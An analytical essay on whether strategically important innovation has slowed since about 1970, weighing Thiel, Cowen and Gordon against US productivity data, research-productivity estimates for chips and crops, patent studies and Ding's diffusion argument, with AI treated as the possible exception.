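# Whether strategically important innovation is slowing, and what the AI race shows

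## The claim, and what "slowing" can mean

The stagnation thesis is the view that technological progress in rich countries, especially the United States, slowed around 1970 and has stayed slow in most fields other than computing. Its best-known proponents are the investor Peter Thiel and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon. According to a narrower version, inventions that determine national power have also become rarer, with artificial intelligence as the one large exception. This version is harder to judge, partly because the three men wrote mostly about living standards and partly because "slowing" can mean several things that need not happen together.

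Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, used travel speed as his plainest evidence of a slowdown in his 2011 essay *The End of the Future*. Ships, railways, cars and aircraft had each in turn moved people faster, until airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003. He also noted that oil cost more in real terms in 2011 than in the crisis of 1979–80, and that nuclear power had never delivered the electricity "too cheap to meter" promised in 1954. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, which built an atomic bomb in about three years, and doubted that Washington could still even start such a project. In The Harvard Salient's 2026 *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he said that "technology" in 1967 meant rockets, supersonic flight, new medicines and high-yield crops as well as computers, while now it usually means computers.

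Thiel's own remarks are less clear about how far AI is the exception than the short version of the thesis suggests. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that little was going on besides AI. That December, in The Spectator's *I've been allergic to AI for a long time* (2025), he listed computers, the internet, mobile phones and cryptocurrency as areas that had kept progressing since the 1970s, then added "maybe now AI". So for Thiel the exception is computing as a whole, with AI as its newest part. Anyone who holds that AI is the only exception has to argue that fifty years of progress in chips and software don't count.

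Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave the thesis its usual name with his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*. He never thought the slowdown was permanent. In a passage in Noahpinion's *Techno-optimism roundup*, he recalls predicting, around the time of the book, that it would most likely end within twenty years. By December 2020 he had listed developments that might end it in *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. They included mRNA vaccines, a gene-editing cure for sickle-cell disease, solar power, car batteries and SpaceX's rockets. The list also had two AI results, the language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's work on protein folding, but most of the entries had little to do with AI. If Cowen's list is right, the slowdown may be ending in several fields at once, which would weaken the idea that AI is the only exception.

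Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is the most pessimistic of the three, but part of his pessimism has nothing to do with invention. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) argued that even if innovation continued at its pace of the two decades before 2007, six "headwinds" (demography, education, inequality, globalization, energy and the environment, and debt) would cut American growth to half or less of its historical rate. By his account, then, weak growth is poor evidence that people are inventing less. He also had doubts about innovation itself, suggesting that the rapid progress of the past 250 years could prove a unique episode.

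The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* recounts a choice Gordon offered audiences. They could keep everything invented before 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, and give up everything newer, or they could keep newer inventions such as the iPhone and Facebook and give up running water. Audiences laughed because the answer was so obvious. This seems weak evidence of a slowdown, because it compares one of the most useful inventions in history with a single decade's output. People in 1912 who had running water would probably also have chosen it over the aeroplane and everything else invented since 1902, and nobody thinks invention had stalled by 1912.

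Critics of the thesis mostly dispute what to count. The University of Washington's *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a rejoinder to the Douthat interview, argues that Thiel expects progress to come as single, visible, physical breakthroughs, when most of it comes from small advances and new combinations of old parts. The smartphone, for example, combined telephony, microprocessors, satellite positioning and the internet. Software also reshapes physical industries such as logistics and drug discovery, which blurs the line Thiel draws between progress in "bits" and stagnation in "atoms". This is a fair criticism of his examples, but the rejoinder doesn't count the small advances, so it doesn't show whether they add up to a great deal.

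The date of the slowdown is less contentious than its cause. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, ridicules Thiel's explanation, which blames the counterculture of the 1960s, but he does not find the idea of stagnation absurd. He points out that the left-wing historians Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner also date a long downturn from the early 1970s. Agreement across that much political distance counts for something. (They may of course all be looking at the same economic statistics.)

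### Which innovations count

Strategic innovation is new technology that changes what a state can do militarily or economically relative to its rivals. In 1940, for example, radar let British commanders locate German bombers that were still over the sea, so a smaller force of fighters could wait on the ground and take off in time to meet them. Other examples are the atomic bomb and, on the economic side, the machine tools that spread through American factories in the late nineteenth century.

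A food-delivery app may reach hundreds of millions of people and make its owners rich, but a country without one gives its rivals no advantage. Strategic importance depends on how a technology is used, so an app that passes a drone's sightings to an artillery crew is strategically important, as radar is. Thiel's favourite example, the end of Concorde, is therefore weak, because Britain and France lost some prestige but no significant power. His energy example is stronger, since cheap electricity supports industry.

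### Four kinds of slowing

Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers in some field. The technology improves by 3 percent a year, a new system takes 8 years from the start of development to its first use, and a rival country does exactly as well. Each later row of the table changes one of these four conditions in a way that people call slowing and keeps the other three the same.

| What changes | Progress per year | Researchers | Progress per 1,000 researchers | Years from start to use | Rival's progress per year |
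|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 3% | 1,000 | 3% | 8 | 3% |
| Progress per year falls | 1.5% | 500 | 3% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Progress per researcher falls | 3% | 2,000 | 1.5% | 8 | 3% |
| New systems take longer to reach use | 3% | 1,000 | 3% | 16 | 3% |
| One country falls behind | 3% | 1,000 | 3% | 8 | 6% |

Progress per year can fall because both countries halve their research staff, as rivals might after a war, even though each remaining researcher achieves as much as before. Progress per researcher can fall while the technology improves at the same rate, if the number of researchers keeps growing. A country can also fall behind without slowing at all if its rival speeds up. Analysts use this last sense when they count the months by which Chinese AI models trail American ones, and it is the only sense that is directly about power.

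A longer delay before use does more harm if it keeps growing. Suppose the delay rises from 8 years to 16 in both countries and then stays there, while laboratories work at the old pace. Equipment in service eventually improves by 3 percent a year again, but its technology is eight years older than it would have been, which makes it about 21 percent worse (1/1.03⁸ ≈ 0.79). If the delay instead keeps growing by one year in every four, an army receives three years' worth of progress every four years. The technology in its hands then improves by about 2.25 percent a year, while technology in the laboratories still improves by 3 percent.

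### Effort and research productivity

One identity links the first two kinds of slowing:

**rate of progress = research productivity × research effort**

Research effort is the number of researchers, or the money spent on research divided by what a researcher costs. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by that effort. If a field advances 3 percent a year with one unit of effort, and later needs two units to advance at the same rate, its research productivity has halved, from 3 percent per unit to 1.5 percent. People who buy or use the technology would notice no slowing. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found this pattern in computer chips, on a far larger scale.

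Thiel uses the same arithmetic. In The Harvard Salient he estimates that universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s. If progress has not slowed since that decade, which produced quantum mechanics and penicillin, he says the average scientist must now be 99 percent less productive. New PhDs are a rough measure of research effort, since many inventors of the 1920s had no doctorate and many people with doctorates now do no research. But even if effort has grown only twentyfold, the fall is still 95 percent. The result depends more on the assumption of equal progress, which Thiel grants for the sake of the calculation and has not measured.

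The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain anything. Thiel distinguishes a "nature" explanation, in which scientists have already made the easy discoveries, from the "nurture" explanation he prefers, in which research became bureaucratic and averse to risk. Either would lower research productivity, so a fall in the ratio does not show which is right. The ratio would also fall if researchers had moved to goals that the chosen measure of progress leaves out, for example if car researchers worked on safety while progress was measured by speed.

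Whether research productivity appears to be falling can also depend on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Once a technology's performance has doubled, another 3 percent improvement is twice as large in absolute terms. If the number of researchers has also doubled, each adds as much absolute performance as before, even though research productivity in percentage terms has halved. Economists generally use percentages because long-run growth is roughly steady in percentage terms. This convention is reasonable, but it makes a decline easier to find.

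Falling research productivity matters for the future even where progress has held up. If productivity halves every twenty years, research effort has to double in the same time to keep progress at 3 percent, but a country's research workforce cannot outgrow its population forever. Once effort stops growing, annual progress starts to fall too.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The identity leaves out diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army after its invention. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that diffusion matters more for national power than being first to invent. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every industry. They raise productivity across a whole economy only after many industries have learned to use them, which takes decades and a large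 supply of ordinary engineers. A country that trains those engineers widely therefore grows faster than one that leads in a single advanced industry, and that growth eventually makes it the stronger power.

Ding's evidence is largely historical. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Germany had the celebrated chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across its industries and pulled ahead. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, while computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

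In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Ding (2023) sorted the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that reflect innovation and those that reflect diffusion, then averaged China's and the United States' world ranks on each set. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but on diffusion it was 47.2 against 26.9. Ding calls this kind of gap between innovation and diffusion a "diffusion deficit" and sees a precedent in the Soviet Union, whose scientific strength led observers to overrate its prospects. The figures deserve some caution, since Ding sorted the indicators himself and an average of ranks weights minor and major indicators equally. They also describe China as it was around 2020.

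The most damaging objection comes from Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University. He argues that people can reliably recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that if its effects take decades to appear, the next change in the balance of power may already be under way without anyone being able to see it. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early, for instance by counting how many different classes of patent mention them. That helps a little, but a wide scatter of patents shows that inventors see many possible uses, which doesn't mean that industries have adopted them. Drezner's point seems right about forecasting, including forecasts about AI, but it leaves Ding's account of the past mostly intact.

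In his 2023 testimony, Ding says that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power, where it may be right to put innovation first. But he adds that there can be a large gap between a military's first use of an advanced system and its adoption throughout the force. Radar fits both points, since Britain gained from having it early and from having connected enough stations to the fighter squadrons by 1940.

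The nine cases below cover three measures that writers on stagnation often cite (US productivity, computer chips, and papers and patents), two kinds of weapon, China's rise in research, and three aspects of AI, the supposed exception. The choice of cases affects the answer, as does giving AI more cases than any other technology. Including nuclear power would make innovation look more stagnant, and including vaccines or reusable rockets would make it look less so.

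## US productivity since 1947

Most arguments for the stagnation thesis start from American labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The official series begins in 1947, so it covers about 25 years before the supposed break and 50 years after it.

### How economists compute it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labor productivity by dividing an index of real output (output adjusted for price changes) by an index of hours worked. The hours include those of the self-employed and of unpaid relatives in family firms. The figure newspapers quote covers nonfarm business, which made up about 76 percent of GDP in 2025, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households.

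An hour of work can yield more because workers have more equipment and software, because they are more skilled, or for some other reason. Economists estimate the first two and call whatever remains total factor productivity (TFP):

**growth in output per hour = capital's share × growth in capital per hour + labour's share × growth in skills + growth in TFP**

The shares are fractions of the total cost of production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the figures for 2019–25. Capital per hour grew 2.2 percent a year, and capital's share was roughly 41 percent, so extra capital contributed 0.41 × 2.2 ≈ 0.9 percentage points. Skills, which the Bureau estimates from the age, education and sex of the workforce, grew 0.5 percent a year and contributed 0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.3 points. Output per hour grew 2.2 percent a year, which leaves 2.2 − 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.0 points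 for TFP growth.

Because TFP is a remainder, it includes economies of scale, the movement of workers and money between industries, and measurement errors as well as invention. If a recession leaves half a restaurant's tables empty, the restaurant's TFP falls even though its cooks are as skilled as before. TFP also leaves out some invention. When a firm buys a server that is twice as fast for the same price, statisticians count most of the improvement as more capital for the buyer.

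### Growth by period, and Gordon's reading

Output per hour in nonfarm business grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, fast enough to double in 25 years. From 1973 to 1995 it grew by about 1.5 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes 47 years. Growth then rose to about 3 percent a year until 2004. It slowed again afterward, averaging 1.5 percent between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. Since then it has averaged 2.2 percent, which equals the average for the whole period since 1947 but is still well below the 1947 to 1973 rate.

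The Bureau's split shows where the recent changes came from, in percentage points a year (rows may not add up because of rounding):

| Period | Output per hour | From capital per hour | From skills | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Changes in TFP growth account for more than half of the productivity slowdown after 2007 and more than half of the recovery after 2019. Skills have contributed 0.3 percentage points to growth throughout.

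Gordon puts the breaks at nearly the same dates, but his data start in 1891. In his 2012 paper, output per hour grew 2.33 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, 1.38 percent from 1972 to 1996, 2.46 percent from 1996 to 2004 and 1.33 percent after that. He attributes the long first period to inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and running water. These took about a century to spread through the economy, and offshoots such as air conditioning and interstate highways were still arriving in the 1950s and 1960s. In his view, computers and the internet lifted growth for only eight years.

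The dates hold up well. The explanation is harder to test because the early 1970s also brought an oil shock and a large influx of young, inexperienced workers. Growth since 2019 is close to his rate for 1891–1972, which a reader of the paper in 2012 would hardly have expected. But it has lasted less than seven years, a little less than the surge he considers temporary, so he could fairly consider this growth temporary too.

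### Why one quarter proves little

The Bureau reported on 5 November 2026 that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. Economists had forecast 2.8 percent, according to Mutikani's Reuters report *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. Productivity was 2.1 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025. The Bureau also raised its estimate of growth in 2024 from 3.0 to 3.2 percent, and in 2025 from 2.1 to 2.3 percent.

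An annualised rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent between the second and third quarters, and compounding that four times gives 3.6 percent. Compounding also magnifies errors, so if later data lowered third-quarter output by a quarter of one percent, the annualised figure would drop to about 2.6 percent.

Corrections of this size are common. The Bureau first put the figure for the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9 percent, then raised it to 5.2 percent, and now puts it at 4.5 percent. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the Bureau had cut its figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, and the November release puts it at 1.4 percent. The Bureau has scheduled its next revision of the third-quarter figure for 8 December.

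Capital Economics, a consultancy, took the 4.9 percent figure as a sign that the AI boom was bringing benefits well beyond the value of investment in data centres. Growth in the next two quarters was 1.2 and 1.4 percent. Quarterly rates since the start of 2024 have ranged from −0.1 to 4.5 percent, while the change from a year earlier has stayed between 2.1 and 3.5 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests judging trends by the change from a year earlier because quarterly rates vary more.

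Longer averages also change with new data. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. That revision and a new fourth-quarter figure raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Growth since 2019 is only 0.7 percentage points faster than in 2007–19, so this one release accounts for more than a quarter of the difference.

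### Explaining the recent rise

In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, breaks down the rise in productivity growth since the start of 2023. Business-sector output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from then to the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 percent in 2005–22. Capital investment and higher utilisation (people and machines working harder or longer than usual) contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP, adjusted for utilisation, grew 0.7 percent a year, up from 0.5 percent. Better technology, as far as TFP captures it, therefore explains perhaps a fifth of the pickup. In the surge of 1996–2004, TFP grew 2 percent a year.

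The pandemic explains the start of the period better than the later years. Output per hour jumped in 2020 as firms cut staff and adopted emergency measures. *Revised Productivity*, a commentary from the data company Haver Analytics, put growth at 2.6 percent a year since the end of 2022, against 1.1 percent in 2013–18. That is a much larger acceleration than the Bureau's comparison of whole business cycles shows. It is probably an overestimate, because productivity fell in 2022 and growth is therefore measured from a low base. Still, growth above 2 percent in 2024, 2025 and the year to September 2026 is hard to attribute to a pandemic recovery that was mostly over by then.

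Recent productivity growth partly reflects weak hiring. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose 2.3 percent while hours rose 0.2 percent. Reuters' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* reported that the economy added 584,000 jobs in 2025, against 2.0 million in 2024. Economists blamed trade and immigration policy, and firms' uncertainty about how many staff they would need as they invested in AI. But weak hiring doesn't explain how the same workforce produced more. If people are simply working harder, productivity can rise only so far. The count of hours may also be wrong. The Productivity Institute warns in its commentary *Q1 2026* that the benchmark data may miss unauthorised immigrants. If so, the figures attribute their output to the workers whom the surveys do count.

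The boom in data centres had added less to productivity growth by 2024 than its size suggests. Computers and other information-processing equipment contributed only 0.1 points to growth in output per hour that year, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s. Software and other intellectual property contributed 0.4 points, and research and development another 0.3. The Bureau has no such breakdown for 2025 yet, but total capital input grew 2.7 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and the estimated contribution of capital fell from 1.1 points to 0.9. Unless the 2026 data look different, much of the increase that Li attributes to investment and utilisation together probably came from utilisation.

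### Estimates of AI's share

Researchers have mostly tried to measure AI's contribution in two ways. One is to ask workers how much time it saves them, as Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming did in a 2025 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Users of generative AI reported saving about 5.4 percent of their working hours, or about 1.4 percent of all hours once non-users are included. Using a standard model of the economy, they estimated that this raised the level of productivity by about 1.1 percent. Spread over the two years after ChatGPT's release, that is around half a percentage point a year, or about half of the pickup that Li found. It is best read as an upper estimate for that date, because people may overstate the time they save or not use it to produce more.

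The other way is to check whether productivity rose more where firms use AI more, and Li's analysis comes closest to doing this. Li subtracted each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2006–19 from its contribution in 2024–25, then compared the difference with the industry's rate of AI adoption in Census surveys. Adoption was highest in professional services, information, finance and education, but of these only professional services contributed noticeably more than before. The test is crude because there are so few industries, and an industry that gained from AI may have lost ground for unrelated reasons. Still, the test should have detected an effect large enough to explain most of the national increase.

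The timing doesn't support AI as the explanation for faster growth either. Models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026 and many more firms used them, while annual productivity growth fell from 3.2 percent to 2.3 percent and then to 2.1 percent in the latest four quarters. AI's contribution could have grown while other factors weakened, but then those factors must have accounted for most of the fast growth in 2024.

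The newest estimate of TFP is weaker still. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, last updated in August 2026, shows ordinary TFP rising 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. Utilisation rose about 1.5 percent, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 percent. The fall probably means that the adjustment, which infers effort from indirect signs such as hours per worker, was too large, or that the output data were too low, rather than that firms got worse at their work. The figure will change, because national output was revised in September, after this update. The Bureau also revises its annual TFP estimates. It raised its 2024 figure for private business from 1.3 percent to 1.5 percent in December 2025, and to 1.6 percent in March 2026.

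Early data on a real surge in productivity growth could be as inconclusive as today's. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which growth switches between a high and a low average, each lasting for years. On data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent probability of a high-growth period based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. The paper also runs the model on data ending in 1997, when the internet boom was already under way. Both probabilities were rising then, and the one based on labour productivity was higher, but neither was conclusive.

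### Lags and the J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called one reason for such delays the "productivity J-curve". Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to reorganise their work around it, and official statistics don't count most of that effort as output. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around new software. Output falls to 90 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten are building something valuable. Two years later all 100 workers are back in production and make 115 units a day. Measured productivity has risen 28 percent from its low, but the true gain is 15 percent. The three economists estimated that counting such hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would put TFP at the end of 2017 nearly 16 percent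 above the official figure.

Something like this may be happening with AI. Fortune (2026) reports that executives in a Federal Reserve study perceived larger gains from AI than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue, a gap the researchers attributed to "delayed output realizations". The weakness of this explanation is that people can use it to dismiss any disappointing number, because early in a J-curve, a technology that will transform the economy can produce the same data as one that will do little.

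Long lags also weaken the stagnation thesis itself. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but the productivity surge that economists credit to computers began around 1995. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, San Francisco Fed president Daly (2026) notes that ChatGPT arrived nearly 70 years after AI's beginnings. If inventions take decades to raise output per hour, the slow growth of 1973–95 is weak evidence of how much people were inventing in those years. It may reflect a shortage of inventions in the 1940s and 1950s or, as Gordon holds, the exhaustion of much older ones. The surge owes much to work done around 1970, when, according to the thesis, innovation slowed.

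### Weapons and codes in the productivity data

Over decades, small differences in productivity growth change what a country can afford. At 1.5 percent a year, output per hour rises from 100 to 145 in 25 years. At 2.2 percent it reaches 172, so a government could buy about 19 percent more military equipment with the same hours of work and the same share of output going to defence. This is an advantage over any rival whose economy has not sped up as well.

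New weapons barely show in the same data. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over several years, less than 1 percent of American output in 1945 alone. Weapons sold by private firms count as business output, but statisticians value them largely by what the government pays, so a weapon that makes a rival's fleet obsolete adds no more to output than a failed one that cost the same. The nonfarm business figures exclude the armed forces, which are part of general government. If an intelligence agency learned to read a rival's encrypted messages, output per hour in American business would not change.

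Even a commercially successful technology must be very large to show up in the national figures. Nonfarm business produces roughly $23 trillion a year, so the 0.2-point upward revisions to growth in 2024 and 2025 each amounted to about $46 billion of output. If a new technology adds less than that in a year, its contribution is smaller than a routine revision. The Bureau separately estimates how much research and development contributes to TFP (0.3 points in 2024), but it counts only privately financed research, which omits the federal money behind much military technology.

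The military and economic benefits of a technology can arrive years apart, as they did with the satellite navigation system GPS. American forces used it to cross the Iraqi desert in 1991, before all its satellites were in orbit, and Iraq had nothing comparable. Delivery firms, farmers and phone makers found most of its civilian uses over the next two decades, and by then its effect on output per hour was hard to separate from the effects of computers, the internet and everything else.

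## Computer chips

People who believe innovation is stagnating usually make an exception for computing, where progress is easiest to measure in chips. Counting the transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do its calculating) doesn't require estimating prices or hours of work. By that measure, the rate of progress held steady from the early 1970s to about 2014, while progress per researcher fell by about 94 percent. Economists disagree about whether research in general follows this pattern, and about what it would imply if it does.

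### Moore's law and its price in researchers

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and chip makers kept roughly to that pace for the next four decades. Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because companies planned their products around it. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its largest server chips of 2014 had more than five billion. The doubling also made computing cheaper. Chips are made on silicon discs called wafers, and for a long time each new generation of wafer cost only a little more than the last, so doubling the transistors on a wafer nearly halved the cost of each one.

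*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much research this steady pace required. It divides the total research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms by the average wage of a highly skilled worker. For example, if chip makers spend $20 million on research in a year when that wage is $20,000, this counts as 1,000 "effective" researchers. If they spend $1.8 billion in a later year when the wage is $100,000, it counts as 18,000. The researchers are called "effective" because the money also pays for laboratories and because someone who earns twice the average wage counts as two people.

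On this measure, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Density grew about 35 percent a year throughout (ln 2 ÷ 2 years, with continuous compounding). Research productivity therefore fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level. Spread over 43 years, the decline is

**ln(18) / 43 ≈ 2.89 / 43 ≈ 0.067, or about 6.7 percent a year.**

At that rate research productivity halves roughly every ten years. The figure of 18 may be somewhat too high, because chip makers' research budgets also cover work that does little for density, such as designing graphics processors, and that work may have grown as a share of the total. But some of that work was needed because chips became denser and designers had to find uses for the extra transistors.

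The result is very different if we count the transistors added rather than the percentage growth. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density by about 3 million. With 18 times as many researchers, each one added about 160,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as a researcher did in 1971. I doubt anyone would conclude that chip engineers had become 160,000 times better at their jobs. A single transistor was a noticeable part of a chip in 1971 and is now one of billions, so percentage growth seems a much better measure of what users gain.

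In the early 2000s about two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips. By the early 2020s rising costs had left only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel. This concentration may matter more for national power than the output of the average researcher, because a government with influence over a few suppliers can try to deny the technology to a rival, as the United States has done to China with export controls.

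### The same pattern in other fields

Bloom and his co-authors found similar declines in almost every area they studied. Yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research devoted to raising them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Calculated the same way as for chips, research productivity fell by 4.5 to 7.9 percent a year. In medicine, they measured new drugs per dollar of research spending, and years of life saved from cancer and heart disease per published study. These ratios also fell, although the one for cancer first rose for about a decade. Research productivity also fell in most of the publicly traded firms they examined.

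"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress across the whole economy by growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen, so research productivity has dropped about fortyfold, halving roughly every 13 years. This is the least secure of the paper's estimates, because TFP reflects much besides invention, but the direction is hard to dispute.

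Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, concludes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the research needed for a given technological improvement keeps rising across very different fields. His review essay for the OECD describes considerable consensus, despite intense debate, that the data show constant percentage gains have tended to need more and more research. The essay qualifies this with "measured in a particular way", and much of the remaining disagreement is about that measure.

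### Patents per research dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom's method doesn't measure ideas directly. It infers the supply of ideas from output growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. They studied the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth, following US firms from 1977 to 2021 by linking Census Bureau records on private employers to patents.

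Their data reproduce the pattern Bloom started from, with growth in sales per worker roughly flat since 1977 while research spending has about tripled after inflation. But patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–16. The ratio fell only among publicly traded firms, the group earlier researchers had relied on. Those firms' share of patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent.

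An extra dollar of research also seems to yield more patents than it used to. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6 percent more in the 2010s. Both figures are below 10 percent, so each firm still faces diminishing returns, but they diminish less steeply than before. The estimates are not causal. A firm that finds a promising new market might increase both its research and its patenting, although that bias would have to grow over time to produce the rising trend.

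One of their own tests points the other way. After accounting for each firm's research, they checked whether firms in general were patenting less than before. They found no steady decline in 16 of 18 versions of this test. One of the two exceptions measures patent grants against research spending, which is the most direct comparison of the 18. In that version, patents grew substantially more slowly than the rise in spending alone would predict.

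The link from patents to growth held up better. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The part of growth that patents don't explain rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily. Fort and her colleagues conclude that research still produces ideas and ideas still help the firms that have them, but something else has slowed growth across firms.

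### How both papers can be right

Much of the conflict disappears when patents, like transistors, are measured by percentage growth. Suppose a firm owns 100 patents and spends $10 million on research to obtain 10 more, so its stock grows by 10 percent. Decades later it owns 1,000, and each research dollar buys 1.5 times as many patents as before. Growing its stock by 10 percent now takes 100 new patents, which cost about $67 million. The firm's patents per dollar have risen by 50 percent, as Fort found, but its percentage growth per dollar has fallen by 85 percent, as Bloom would predict.

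Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research predicts a larger flow of patents but does not guarantee that the stock grows faster. They add that the nation's total stock of patents did grow faster over the period. But for Bloom's ratio to hold steady, that growth rate would have had to triple, as research spending did.

Another difference is that Bloom follows individual technologies such as chips and corn, while Fort's data cover the whole range of patenting firms, which can move into new fields when old ones are exhausted. Breakthrough patents (those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones) surged with personal computers and the internet, fell sharply, and had begun to recover by the end of the data. Fort and her co-authors note that this pattern fits diminishing returns within each technology, with basic research occasionally opening a new one. If so, the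 important question is how often new fields appear, and 45 years of data with one large burst are not enough to answer it.

The objection about markets is weakest for chips. Farmers may refuse to buy a better seed, which would hold down yields even if plant breeders were doing well, but transistor density is a physical property of the best chips on sale. Even if markets have affected American growth, they can't easily explain why doubling density came to take 18 times as many researchers.

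### Whether a patent is a fair unit

A patent is a direct sign of an invention, because an examiner has to accept that the invention is new and a firm has to think it worth the fees. But firms keep many inventions secret, and chip makers are especially secretive about manufacturing. Changes in the law also affect what firms patent. The economists Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found that American chip firms patented far more per research dollar after courts strengthened patent rights in the 1980s, largely to have patents to trade in disputes with rivals. Some of the increase in patents per dollar since 1977 could therefore come from firms patenting more of their inventions, rather than inventing more per dollar.

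Fort and her colleagues tried to keep self-protective patents from distorting their results by counting citations from other firms, which such patents should attract less often, and by counting breakthroughs. Both measures were higher per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. They also argue that a flood of worthless patents would have weakened the link between patents and sales, but that link did not weaken. These are good checks, but they cannot cover ideas that nobody patents, which the researchers concede might matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

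The kind of invention behind a patent has changed as well. Manufacturing firms produced 73 percent of breakthrough patents in the 1970s and 12 percent in the 2010s, when firms in information industries such as software and telecommunications produced 37 percent. Some former manufacturers have simply stopped running factories. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in the United States and has TSMC make them. Even so, a count that treats a software patent and a jet-engine patent as equal says little about military strength. (Whether patents have become less disruptive is a separate question, which depends on how later patents cite them.)

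### Markets and rivals

If ideas are as plentiful as ever, something else must explain slow growth. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, the cause is that markets reward better firms less than they used to. National productivity is an average of firms' productivity weighted by their size, so it can stall even while every firm improves. Suppose two firms have equal workforces, and one produces 100 units per worker per hour while the other produces 200, for an average of 150. If both improve by 10 percent and their sizes stay the same, the average rises to 165. If the weaker firm also grows to 60 percent of the workforce, the average reaches only 154.

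The essay cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in US data: firms' own productivity grew about as fast as before, while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute most of the loss of dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with leaders. The essay doesn't settle why this happened, but mentions market power, regulation and poorer financing as possible causes. Its claim that breakthroughs per research dollar have tripled comes from an earlier draft of Fort's paper. The 2026 version reports only that this ratio ended above its starting level.

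Timing is a problem for this explanation. In Fort's data, the part of growth unrelated to patents rose until the early 1990s, so whatever dragged it down later cannot have caused a slowdown that began around 1973. The patent data start in 1977, so they cannot show whether invention fell just before then. The later decline in growth unrelated to patents could mean that markets got worse, but it could also mean that new ideas became less useful to firms other than their inventors, which is close to what believers in stagnation think happened.

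*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) suggests another mechanism. It found that returns to research rose sharply in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with signs that research was becoming obsolete faster because rivals overtook it. A firm can then gain much more from its research than the economy does, because part of its gain comes at competitors' expense. States in an arms race are in a similar position, except that their aim is to gain relative to their rivals.

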